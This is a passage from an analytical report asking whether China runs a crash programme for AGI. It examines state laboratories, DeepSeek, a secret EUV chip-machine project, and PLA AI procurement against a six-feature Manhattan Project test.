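China's restrictions on American chips are the strongest evidence of its priorities. Brookings reports that after Washington relaxed export controls on Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100, the Chinese government restricted imports of it to protect China's own chip industry. Chinese officials were apparently willing to slow their AI companies down to become independent of Nvidia later, which makes sense if they expect the competition to last for many years. If they believed the first country to reach AGI would win permanently, they would want every H200 they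 could get.

### The state laboratories

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) might be the headquarters of a central programme, if one existed in the open. Beijing's city government set it up in 2020 with support from the science and education ministries, and the city's two leading universities are partners. Its director is Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision expert who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles. BIGAI aims to build "general intelligent agents" with core human mental abilities, so "AGI" is a fair translation in its case.

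But BIGAI does not direct the rest of Chinese AI. Zhu has long doubted that bigger language models will lead to general intelligence, and his institute works on an alternative. Most of China's well-known models come from companies committed to language models. Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are separate state-backed institutions with their own directors and projects, and in 2024 the Chinese Academy of Sciences added a centre for AGI software. Johnson describes nobody with power over these laboratories comparable to Groves's power over the competing methods in the Manhattan Project.

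The work in Wuhan, a city of more than ten million people, comes closer to a large joint project. Hannas and his CSET colleagues describe an attempt to use AI throughout the city's industry, commerce and administration so that it learns from real activity and becomes more general over time. They see this as a possible alternative route to AGI and expect China to extend it to other places. The Chinese state can open a whole city to such a project, which an American company could not do. Nobody has shown that a system can reach general intelligence this way, and the project would be useful to Wuhan's managers and police even if it never did.

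Other provinces have mostly used grants and contests. Inner Mongolia held an AGI application competition in December 2023 that attracted more than 120 companies. Days later, Anhui helped host another with over 300 teams and offered some winners millions in subsidies if they set up locally. Johnson treats this as central direction combined with local experiments. This approach also resembles how Chinese provinces have long competed for electric-car factories, and it tends to scatter talent.

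The best-known Chinese models come from companies that compete with one another. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) lists recent releases by Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. One ranking placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, and newer models had pushed it down to ninth by September. China's public models were getting better, whereas they should have weakened if the state had moved the best researchers into secret work.

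### DeepSeek and the limits of state control

In early 2025 DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, was still funding all of DeepSeek's work, and Liang said openly that his goal was AGI. Within weeks of R1's success he had met Xi and Premier Li Qiang. ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD had the best seats at the meeting with Xi. The meeting with Li was about the government's annual work report, which then promoted wider use of large models and AI-equipped phones. Liang did not get a national AGI project, if he had asked for one.

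The state has since tightened its control over leading AI staff. Early in 2026 it began restricting their foreign travel at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that in September the state extended the rule to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need official approval for even a short trip abroad. China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. Officials had grown more worried about losing technology after Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and then limited American investment in other sensitive firms.

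These travel rules look more like the Manhattan Project than anything else the Chinese government has done in AI. They show that officials regard leading researchers as a strategic resource and fear that the United States will obtain their knowledge. But a state can stop engineers from leaving without telling them what to build. The staff at Los Alamos worked under guards and censors, but the government had also given them a single assignment. The Chinese state does not seem to have done the same with DeepSeek's staff.

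Regulators sometimes slow the companies down. Baidu showed its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023, then waited months for rules and a licence before releasing it to the public. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reports that in September 2026 the cyberspace regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' questions to Anthropic's Claude. A government running a crash programme might have overlooked such matters. DeepSeek, meanwhile, was preparing to sell shares on the Shanghai stock exchange, according to the Bulgarian site Dir.bg. The leadership could still direct a listed company, but the plan suggests that DeepSeek expected to remain a separate business.

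Chinese officials have sometimes asked for something much more specific. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, which finds security flaws in software, alarmed the Chinese government, which pushed Chinese companies to match it. Z.ai said in August that it had, but this is hard to assess without independent tests. The companies had a rival to match and a fairly clear product to build, since testers can compare how many flaws two models find, but the government left the work to existing companies.

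Z.ai also plans to work on recursive self-improvement. Its co-founder Tang Jie told staff in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on this "Touch High Project", and he promised billions for safety research. State-led funds have invested in Z.ai, so the government has some influence, but the public account of Touch High describes a company research programme.

### Chen's article and the American calls to slow down

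On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin published a long article on AI in a magazine run by the cyberspace regulator. He called AI the main arena of global technological competition, without attributing this view to any particular American provocation. In Cowhig's translation, Chen wants China to use its system's ability to mobilise "nationwide resources" and, in the same sentence, to take an "application-oriented approach". Johnson could cite the first phrase as support for his position, and Brookings could cite the second for its own.

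Most of the article is about the dangers of AI. Caixin, which reprinted the opening in Chinese, headlined it as an article on AI governance. Chen lists six risks, from political rumours and cyberattacks to changes in warfare. He wants a national platform to supervise AI security and more research on chips, software and the basic principles of AI. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), a summary for foreign readers, leaves out the mobilisation sentence. Chen is responsible for catching spies and protecting the Party, so his article is good evidence of what worries the security services, but it does not show that he or anyone else runs an AGI programme.

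The article appeared a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow development in an essay that also argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that the timing was deliberate and notes that Chen did not mention such appeals. Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American appeals "fearmongering" and that the state newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of following a Cold War manual.

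This refusal is weak evidence of a secret AGI project, because a government that was behind and suspected its rival of trying to keep it there would also reject a slowdown. Mint reports that engineers at China's top laboratories still thought they trailed the Americans by months or more, and that some considered an existential threat remote. In July, Xi had said that AI must always remain under human control. He also compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to Xinhua. He objected to countries that put their own security above everyone else's, probably a reference to American export controls.

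### How China scores on the six-feature test

| Feature | Two Bombs, One Satellite | Chinese work on general AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One defined product | Yes: nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite | No: adoption targets and many competing models |
| One authority | Zhou Enlai's special committee | No: ministries, provinces and companies each direct their own work |
| Concentrated resources | Yes, even during a famine | Partly: very large sums, but spread widely |
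| Priority over other claims | Yes | Weak: China's chip industry and political control can come first |
| Secrecy | Yes | Partly: travel limits, but many public models and papers |
| Aim of beating a rival | Yes: catching up with hostile nuclear powers | Yes, alongside economic growth |

The most plausible Chinese counterpart to Leslie Groves is Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who leads the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body created in 2023. He has high rank and direct access to Xi. But he oversees science and technology in general, and he has said in public that China will not "blindly follow trends" or compete without restraint. ChinaTalk's Believer calls that diplomatic talk, and it may be. Ordering Alibaba to lend its chips to DeepSeek, or closing one state laboratory to staff another, would be stronger evidence than Ding's statements, but he has done neither.

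China therefore clearly meets only one part of the test, the aim of beating a rival. It partly meets two others, since AI is a national priority and companies and the state together spend heavily on it. The public evidence does not show a crash programme for AGI. It cannot exclude a smaller secret project inside a company or a military institute, but such a project would have to do without most of China's leading researchers, who are visibly working elsewhere.

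China could centralise its AI development quickly, because it already has the chips, the engineers and a political system that can reassign both. ChinaTalk said it would reconsider its view if the government or large investors began to centralise resources radically and changed their public tone. Beijing's response to Mythos suggests how that might start. Next time, the government might decide that asking several companies to match an American model was too slow, and put one of them in charge of the others' chips.

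## China: the secret project to build advanced chip-making machines

China appears to have one secret programme that looks much like the Manhattan Project, but it is building a machine for printing chips rather than an AI model. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and so far only the Dutch company ASML has made an EUV machine that works in a factory. People who knew the project compared it to the Manhattan Project.

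### Why EUV machines limit the supply of AI chips

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then cut the pattern into the material below. Finer patterns fit more of the tiny switches that do the computing into the same space. How fine they can be depends largely on the light's wavelength, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. The best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and focus it through a layer of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

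A DUV machine can still make fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. Each extra exposure costs money and adds a chance of error. If each one spoiled 2% of the chips, for example, twenty extra exposures would leave only two-thirds of them working. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, this method works down to the generation called "7 nanometres", which is as far as Chinese factories have got in volume. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC reached that generation in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips. (The names no longer measure anything on the chip.)

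An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. This turns the tin into plasma at about 200,000°C, which gives off EUV light. Glass and air absorb that light, so the machine works in a near-vacuum and uses extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors direct the light onto a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and from there onto the wafer. Each mirror absorbs some of the light, so the source has to be powerful. ASML's most advanced machines weigh 180 tons and have more than 100,000 parts, and an EUV machine costs around $250 million. 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the company's output at 44 machines in 2025 and about 65 in 2026, which is the entire world supply.

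### What the export controls forbid

The controls apply at several points in the supply chain. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, with exceptions such as Nvidia's H200. In 2019 it also barred American companies from supplying the Chinese electronics company Huawei without a licence, and in 2020 Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories.

Washington began pressing the Netherlands over chip-making machines in 2018, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. After American officials asked whether one had reached China, ASML supplied a list of its machines. The list showed 314 running worldwide, 26 retired and none in mainland China, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026).

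Controls on DUV machines are looser. China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024. Later rules blocked many advanced models, but some Chinese factories can still buy a 2015 ASML model that can make 7-nanometre chips. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would stop those sales and restrict servicing. ASML's own contracts also forbid its main suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else.

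Huawei has had to work around these constraints. In 2023 it sold a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had made without EUV (Infobae, *Un experto aseguró que China está 15 años atrasada en la tecnología*, 2026). It now also stacks layers of circuits to shorten the connections between them (Huawei, 2026). But in September 2026 Huawei executive Richard Yu said that China's advanced factories could not meet demand, including for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Two days later, Huawei launched a new flagship phone. If Beijing were running a crash programme in AI, it would probably have reserved that scarce capacity for Ascend.

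### What Reuters found in Shenzhen

Reuters reported that the team completed the prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, many times the space ASML's machines need, because the engineers could not match ASML's compact design. It had produced EUV light but not yet a working chip.

Former ASML engineers, many of them born in China and recently retired, built the machine largely by reverse-engineering ASML's technology. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, then found former colleagues there who were also using aliases. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk. The project gets parts from old ASML machines and second-hand markets, sometimes through companies that hide the real buyer.

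Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Employees on its chip teams often sleep at work during the week, and the company keeps the teams apart so that none knows what the others are doing. Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders. The Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, led by Ding Xuexiang, ranks above Huawei in the project. The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

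The central claims rest on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. A third person supported the account of Huawei's role, and another independently confirmed the false identity cards. There is better documentary evidence for the project's background than for the prototype. Policy papers show that China offered foreign-based chip experts bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000, and auction listings show sales of old ASML equipment. Patent filings show that a team under Lin Nan, a former head of light-source technology at ASML, filed eight EUV patents in 18 months, but Asia Times notes that no public information connects Lin to the Shenzhen laboratory.

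Ding's role is also partly inferred. State media say he runs China's semiconductor strategy, and Reuters places the EUV project under that strategy. This does not establish that he chooses between designs or settles disputes, as Groves did. Reuters also did not give the power of the prototype's light source, which would help outsiders judge how far along the prototype is.

### Denials and progress in 2026

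Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not answer Reuters' questions. The state-aligned newspaper *Global Times* mocked the article for relying on anonymous sources but, as Asia Times points out, did not deny that the laboratory existed. That proves little, since Beijing might not want to discuss the laboratory whether or not it exists. Yu's on-the-record comments in September 2026 are better evidence. He said China was developing EUV equipment, but he gave no timetable and still described DUV as the basis of Chinese production. Many other accounts add no independent evidence. TrendForce (2026), for example, repeats the Manhattan Project comparison and relies on Reuters for its information about the prototype.

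The prototype had still produced no chips by August 2026, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Work on light sources is easier to follow because some of it is public. In October the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a switched-off light source in Shanghai and claimed an output of 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with about 10 watts in ASML's demonstration machines of 2007. However, Langdao seems to measure the light at the plasma, while ASML measures what remains after a mirror has collected it.

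A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology reportedly has an EUV light source that produces about 100 watts, compared with nearly 600 for ASML's. It passes an electric current through vaporised tin, a method that is hard to scale up. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* reports that only one EUV machine with this type of source was ever delivered, in 2011.

China made more visible progress with DUV. In July, a little-known state company called Aishengna began making immersion DUV machines after absorbing teams from two Chinese lithography firms, SMEE and Yuliangsheng, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). It planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year. Even these machines may depend on foreign parts. The leading Chinese model uses lenses from the German firm Zeiss, according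 to a *Financial Times* report cited in Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

### How far the prototype is from a factory

Forecasts for Chinese EUV range from 2028 to the 2040s, partly because they are about different things.

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
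| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| UBS analysts | Chinese EUV technology | 2036 or later |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial production of 5-nanometre chips | 2037–2044 |
| Frank Rohmund of Zeiss | Chinese EUV machines | About 2041 |

The Shenzhen team could meet its 2030 date and still be ten years from supplying factories. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV machines did not reach the market until 2019.

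The AI Futures Project made two estimates of when China might produce 5-nanometre chips with its own EUV machines, both based on ASML's history. The first adds the 23 years between the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 and TSMC's first 5-nanometre production in 2020 to a Chinese start in either 2015 or 2021, which gives 2038 or 2044. The second treats the Shenzhen prototype as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006–2008, which came 12 to 14 years before the same milestone, and gives 2037 to 2039. Both estimates rest on a single example. China could be faster because its government is paying and EUV has already been shown to work, whereas ASML had to persuade customers and suppliers that it would be profitable. China could also be slower because its suppliers are weaker. For example, Chinese firms make less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings that even ordinary DUV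 machines use.

Industry estimates are also long, but some come from interested parties. Rohmund told Bloomberg that China would need about 15 years and that export controls speed up Chinese innovation, according to Kyriasoglou and Engle's *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says much the same. Both claims support selling more equipment to China. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, has less obvious reason to favour such claims. In The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, he accepts that China could manage a one-off demonstration but thinks a machine for mass production is unlikely within ten years.

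### The six-feature test

| Feature | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One defined product | A machine that prints working chips, with a deadline | Yes |
| One authority | Ding's commission above, Huawei coordinating | Partly |
| Concentrated resources | Thousands of engineers, but no published budget | Probably |
| Priority over other claims | The Party's call for "extraordinary measures" on chips, and limits on H200 imports | Probably |
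| Secrecy | False names and isolated teams | Yes, if Reuters' sources are right |
| Aim of beating a rival | Independence from American technology comes first | Partly |

If the Reuters account is accurate, the secret project is much closer to a crash programme than anything China is known to be doing in general AI. The biggest doubt is whether anyone has authority over the whole effort. A Bernstein analyst quoted by Stanciuc says Huawei plays "a project management role" in the DUV effort, and merging rival teams into Aishengna is the kind of decision Groves might have made. But the AI Futures Project could not establish how the Shenzhen project relates to a separate EUV effort at SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng's parent company, with which Huawei denies any affiliation. It also cites a recent article by Chinese academics and chip executives still urging the government to draw up plans for a Chinese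 ASML, which suggests that they either did not know about the secret project or did not think it was enough.

The project's spending is also hard to judge. China's main chip investment fund has about $48 billion for its third phase, but that covers the whole industry. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, written before the Reuters investigation, warns that such funding often produces duplicate projects and exaggerated claims. The EUV project could be a concentrated effort without costing anything like the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. ASML took nearly two decades to develop its EUV machines but spent only "billions of euros" on research.

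The project's purpose is less like the Manhattan Project's. One of Reuters' sources said that China "wants the United States 100% kicked out of its supply chains". China would achieve that even if its machines were slower and more expensive than ASML's. The project would also produce chip-making machines rather than a weapon. A factory would still have to make the chips, and someone would have to decide whether the chips went to the army, a state laboratory or a dozen competing companies. A successful EUV programme would make an AI crash programme easier to supply, but China could also use the chips to continue its present scattered approach.

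### Why a known machine suits a crash programme

The Soviet bomb project may be a better comparison than the American one. Soviet physicists knew from 1945 that a bomb was possible, and spies had given them much of the American design. China's EUV engineers are in a similar position. ASML tried xenon as its light source before switching to tin, so a Chinese team can skip that step. The team also knows which specialists to hire and which parts to look for.

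A known design also lets managers divide the work. They can assign the light source to one institute and the mirrors to another, and give each a numerical target. Lin's team, for instance, reported converting 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, against a commercial standard of 5.5%, so the government has a rough idea of how much is left to do. The teams can work in isolation because someone already knows how the parts fit together. Nobody can write a similar list of parts and targets for AGI research, and secrecy does more damage there because scientists do not know in advance whose results they will need.

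Companies copy AI models too, but a copied model may be out of date within months. If Chinese engineers matched ASML's 2020 machine in 2035, their machine would still be a large improvement on DUV.

Knowing the design will not solve the manufacturing problems. Ahn says EUV is "not a technology you can brute-force", and points out that the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, once the leaders in lithography, never mastered it. Unlike a bomb, which had to work only once, a lithography machine has to print wafers day and night for years with very few faults. Its makers can find most of those faults only with help from a factory that uses it, and Chinese chipmakers have preferred foreign machines. American Affairs argues that without American controls, these chipmakers would have stayed reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools.

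Beijing can order factories to use the machines and cover their losses, but it would also need many machines. Aishengna plans to build 20 of the much simpler DUV machines in 2027. If Chinese firms eventually built EUV machines at that rate, they would need almost 16 years to match the 314 that ASML's customers already run.

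## China: how the armed forces buy and develop AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes thousands of requests for AI, mostly for small pieces of software or equipment, and often wants them within months. This is almost the opposite of the work in Shenzhen, where engineers have one machine to build.

### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping phases, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Mechanisation gives the PLA modern machines. Informatisation connects them through computer networks, which improve command and guide precise strikes. Intelligentisation adds AI and other new technologies. In a 2017 speech, Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentisation and gave it until 2020 to complete basic mechanisation, so it was starting on AI before it had finished the first phase.

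Western analysts often trace the PLA's interest in machine decision-making to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Good Go players rely heavily on judgement because nobody can calculate every line of play, so AlphaGo's win suggested that a program might one day advise a general. Xi's speech came nineteen months later, which fits this account but does not prove it. War is much harder for a program to learn than Go, because Go has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and a program can practise against itself millions of times.

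Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) draws on Chinese-language plans, journals and media reports to give an early picture of the PLA's thinking about AI. These sources show what officers hope to do with AI, and their interest in it stems from PLA doctrine. Under "system destruction warfare", the PLA would paralyse an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that hold its forces together. Under "multi-domain precision warfare", AI would help to find those weak points.

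Suppose an American fleet is approaching Taiwan. A satellite detects several ships, and another sensor picks up their radio signals. Software compares both with the positions that merchant ships broadcast to rule out freighters. A second program identifies the ship relaying orders to the others, and a third proposes a missile that can reach it. Each step is a separate software problem, so China's military can buy the parts separately even if it has one overall plan.

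### What the army asks for

In its February 2026 wish-list study, CSET examined more than 9,000 public PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. Many were about finding targets. The PLA wanted software that could spot camouflaged people, recognise submarines by their sound, and help missiles tell a target from its background. Requests for tracking ships, submarines and satellites were especially common, which suggests the PLA wants to offset American strengths at sea and in space.

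Other requests dealt with drones. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away, and others were for ways to pass data within a swarm. The army also wanted decision support systems, which gather information and suggest actions to a commander. Some of these would use news and social media to predict unrest or political tension abroad.

For information operations, one buyer wanted a deepfake system that could put one person's face on another's body, with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The cyber requests included decoys to lure intruders and a tool for testing encryption methods. One of those methods seems to be MISTY1, which the Japanese government used until 2013, so the PLA may hope to read old messages it has intercepted.

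Many of the listed requests were more mundane, such as predicting fog, translating Ukrainian documents and checking phones for signs of gambling. CSET found no requests for major weapons. Most budgets were small, and many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver.

CSET's researchers included some doubtful cases and note that the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object a sensor detects. The requests are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot easily check the selection. The researchers also could not tell which projects worked or whether any unit adopted them.

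### Who wins the contracts

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) looked at the next stage, when the army announces who won a contract, in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*. They searched award notices from 2023 and 2024 for Chinese keywords and had an OpenAI language model judge whether each notice was about AI. Where the keywords and the model disagreed, a person decided. This left 2,857 notices.

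Their broad definition of AI covered anything that might involve AI software, hardware that could run it, or data collection and labelling. Virtual reality and logistics systems could also count, so the total probably includes many projects that most people would not call AI.

Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 listed a value, for a total of $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. At the data-centre prices used earlier, the average contract would pay for six H100 chips and their share of the building, and all 2,090 would pay for about 13,000. If the other notices were worth as much on average, the army awarded about $370 million a year. That is roughly 0.1% of China's 2025 military spending, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put at $336 billion, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*.

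McFaul and his colleagues then studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. The table's number of contracts for state-owned companies is an estimate based on the study's other figures.

| Type of supplier | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
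| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

The state's traditional suppliers still got most of the money. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90. A CETC institute in Nanjing won a $5.1 million contract, about twenty times the average, for a system to combine large amounts of data. But about 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and the top 25 took only 23% of the total.

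Part of the data for early 2023 is missing, so McFaul and colleagues compared only the period from May to December in each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, or 20%, although the study gives 16%. The value of the notices rose by 12.5%. That is above the 10% in Wallace's definition of an arms race, but it is not adjusted for inflation and covers a tiny part of the military budget.

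The published awards may miss much of the PLA's AI spending. An earlier CSET study, published in 2021, found 343 AI equipment contracts among more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020. It estimated that AI accounted for 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts, which must refer to a smaller group of records, since 343 is only 0.5% of 66,000. CSET also estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American armed forces. That is over four times the annual total suggested by the 2023–2024 awards. The PLA is very unlikely to have cut its AI spending by three-quarters since 2020, so the difference probably comes from the data available to each study and what each one counted.

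The counts of 343 and 2,857 contracts can't be compared to measure growth, because they cover different periods and use different definitions. Most of the army's AI suppliers in 2020 were already private technology companies founded after 2010, so the role of private suppliers is not as new as the 2025 study might suggest.

The biggest omission is classified work. McFaul and his colleagues had only public documents and say their total is almost certainly too low. They add that companies that do well on public contracts may get access to private ones, which the army offers by invitation and can be more profitable. Small public contracts may therefore give companies access to a larger secret market.

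### What military-civil fusion delivers

Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China tries to make civilian technology and companies serve the armed forces, and military technology serve the civilian economy. Officials have used the phrase less in public in recent years, but their aims seem much the same.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, shows the policy working as intended. A former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016, and two regional governments invested in it. It later sold the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe the sale as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. Tengden was not a typical start-up, however, because its founder and much of its money came from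 the state.

Civilian universities do military work too. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 of the contracts in the study. According to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, one was for a maritime "kill web", a network that lets many sensors pass targets to many weapons. The university also had contracts to track fast-moving targets and generate designs for underwater drones. East China Normal University won five contracts, although an Australian index of Chinese universities' defence ties rates it low risk.

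The PLA has so many suppliers that the United States has no obvious company to sanction. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, McFaul says the range of technologies shows that America has limited ability to constrain the PLA. It is less clear that the policy created this range, since China's technology industry was growing rapidly anyway and its companies would have looked for military customers without the policy. Many PLA requests still exclude newer companies by requiring bidders to have been in business for at least three years.

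The PLA can get language models more easily than weapons. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a military laboratory can download one and run it on its own computers without the company's help. CSET found PLA requests to install DeepSeek models in a set of documents that ends in December 2024, a month before R1 made the company famous. These requests show early interest, but not that any unit later used the models in operations.

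Chinese military researchers have also reportedly used closed American models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). If so, the PLA can benefit from the best civilian models, including American ones, without paying to develop its own. That weakens the military case for an expensive secret programme, at least while other people's models are good enough.

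### What American officials report

The Pentagon's *Annual Report to Congress* on China's armed forces, published in December 2025, said that China had been catching up in generative AI, which produces text and images, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) adds that the Pentagon saw progress in military AI, biotechnology, quantum technology and semiconductors, partly thanks to American technology. These accounts do not mention a central AI project.

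The Pentagon also stressed that Xi wants the PLA to reach a set of goals by 2027, its hundredth anniversary, including the ability to fight over Taiwan. In March 2026, American intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026). The two assessments are compatible, because the PLA can prepare for a war that China's leaders have not decided to start.

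Such a deadline encourages the army to buy things that will work soon. An officer who has to be ready by 2027 has more use for better sonar software within six months than for a research project that might produce AGI in the 2030s.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2026 report, as summarised by the Syrian state news agency SANA, found that PLA exercises that year had used AI to recognise targets, assign them to weapons and support commanders. China also displayed a drone swarm system called Atlas and a large aircraft, Jiutian, that can launch smaller drones. This newer evidence goes further than the procurement studies, which could not show that anyone had used the products. But an army stages its exercises and chooses what to display, so neither the exercises nor the displays show how well the systems would work against an enemy trying to jam or deceive them.

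### Data, testing, trust, chips and purges

Chinese researchers see the shortage of varied, realistic data as an obstacle to getting unmanned systems to recognise their surroundings, according to the commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*. China has no recent war of its own to learn from, so its engineers have to rely on exercises, simulations or other countries' wars. The commission thought data on how Russian drones have performed in Ukraine might help.

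A lack of combat data also makes systems harder to test, and some of the contracts suggest the PLA knows this. Beijing Jiaotong University won one for software to analyse uncertainty in AI that learns by trial and error, and Tsinghua University won another for virtual targets designed to fool drones. Tests with these tools can reveal many faults, but not those the test designers fail to anticipate.

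The PLA's leaders doubt their officers' ability to make good decisions, and CSET thinks this is one reason they want decision support systems. But someone still has to notice when the software is wrong, and an officer whose superiors do not trust his judgement may find it safer to follow a bad recommendation than to overrule it. CSET reported in 2021 that some PLA officers had also expressed serious reservations about weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval. Chinese scholars worry about keeping military networks secure, and an enemy who got into one could feed its AI false information.

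Export controls on chips probably do more to prevent one large military AI project than hundreds of small ones. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, while a small model that recognises ships needs few, and smugglers can supply those. The PLA has asked for both Nvidia's and AMD's chips. The Pentagon says that export restrictions have held back China's AI industry, but it also thinks smugglers have probably supplied chips to DeepSeek and Huawei for projects that could have military uses.

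Foreign observers discuss the purges openly, while Chinese officers do not. Xi has removed many senior officers and defence-industry leaders, but Erickson (2026) says in *Latest Pentagon Report* that the Pentagon still saw progress towards the 2027 goals. Gertz reports in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* that the commission found the purges had concentrated military authority to a degree not seen since Mao Zedong. This could make it easier for Xi to order a crash programme, but running one would be harder. It would need a manager like Groves who was willing to take large risks, and officers who have watched their colleagues disappear have good reason to avoid risk.

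### One programme or many

The number of contracts does not show whether the PLA has a single AI programme, because Groves also bought from many companies for the Manhattan Project. His purchases depended on one another, and the electromagnetic plant was useless without its magnets. Most of the PLA's projects would be useful on their own. A program that translates Ukrainian, for example, will work even if the sonar project fails.

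Some buyers also seem to be duplicating one another's work. CSET found several military sites requesting surveillance systems with very similar requirements. The sites may have used a common template, but a central programme would more likely have ordered one system for them all. The public evidence therefore suggests many small projects with a shared doctrine. The buyers see the United States as their rival, but they are not working towards a common product, and nobody has identified an official who runs all the projects.

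A classified programme could change that judgement, depending on its size and purpose. One on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost China about $78 billion in its peak year, or 23% of the country's estimated military spending. The PLA could hardly hide that inside its existing budget without cutting ships, aircraft or pay, and outsiders would probably notice the cuts.

A smaller programme would be much easier to hide. One per cent of China's military spending, about $3.4 billion, would buy a data centre with roughly 80,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a concealed site of that size, and none of its purchases would have to appear in a public notice. It could train useful military models, but it would be small compared with the leading American sites.

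The most plausible secret programme would join the PLA's separate sensors, drones and command software into one system for a war over Taiwan, and would have little to do with AGI. It would have a defined product, a clear rival and perhaps a deadline. If one commander also had the authority and resources to finish it, it could meet most of the six-feature test. If the PLA bought many of the parts through small public contracts and kept the work of connecting them secret, the public notices would look much as they do now.

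## Russia: national ambition, wartime drones and scarce computing power

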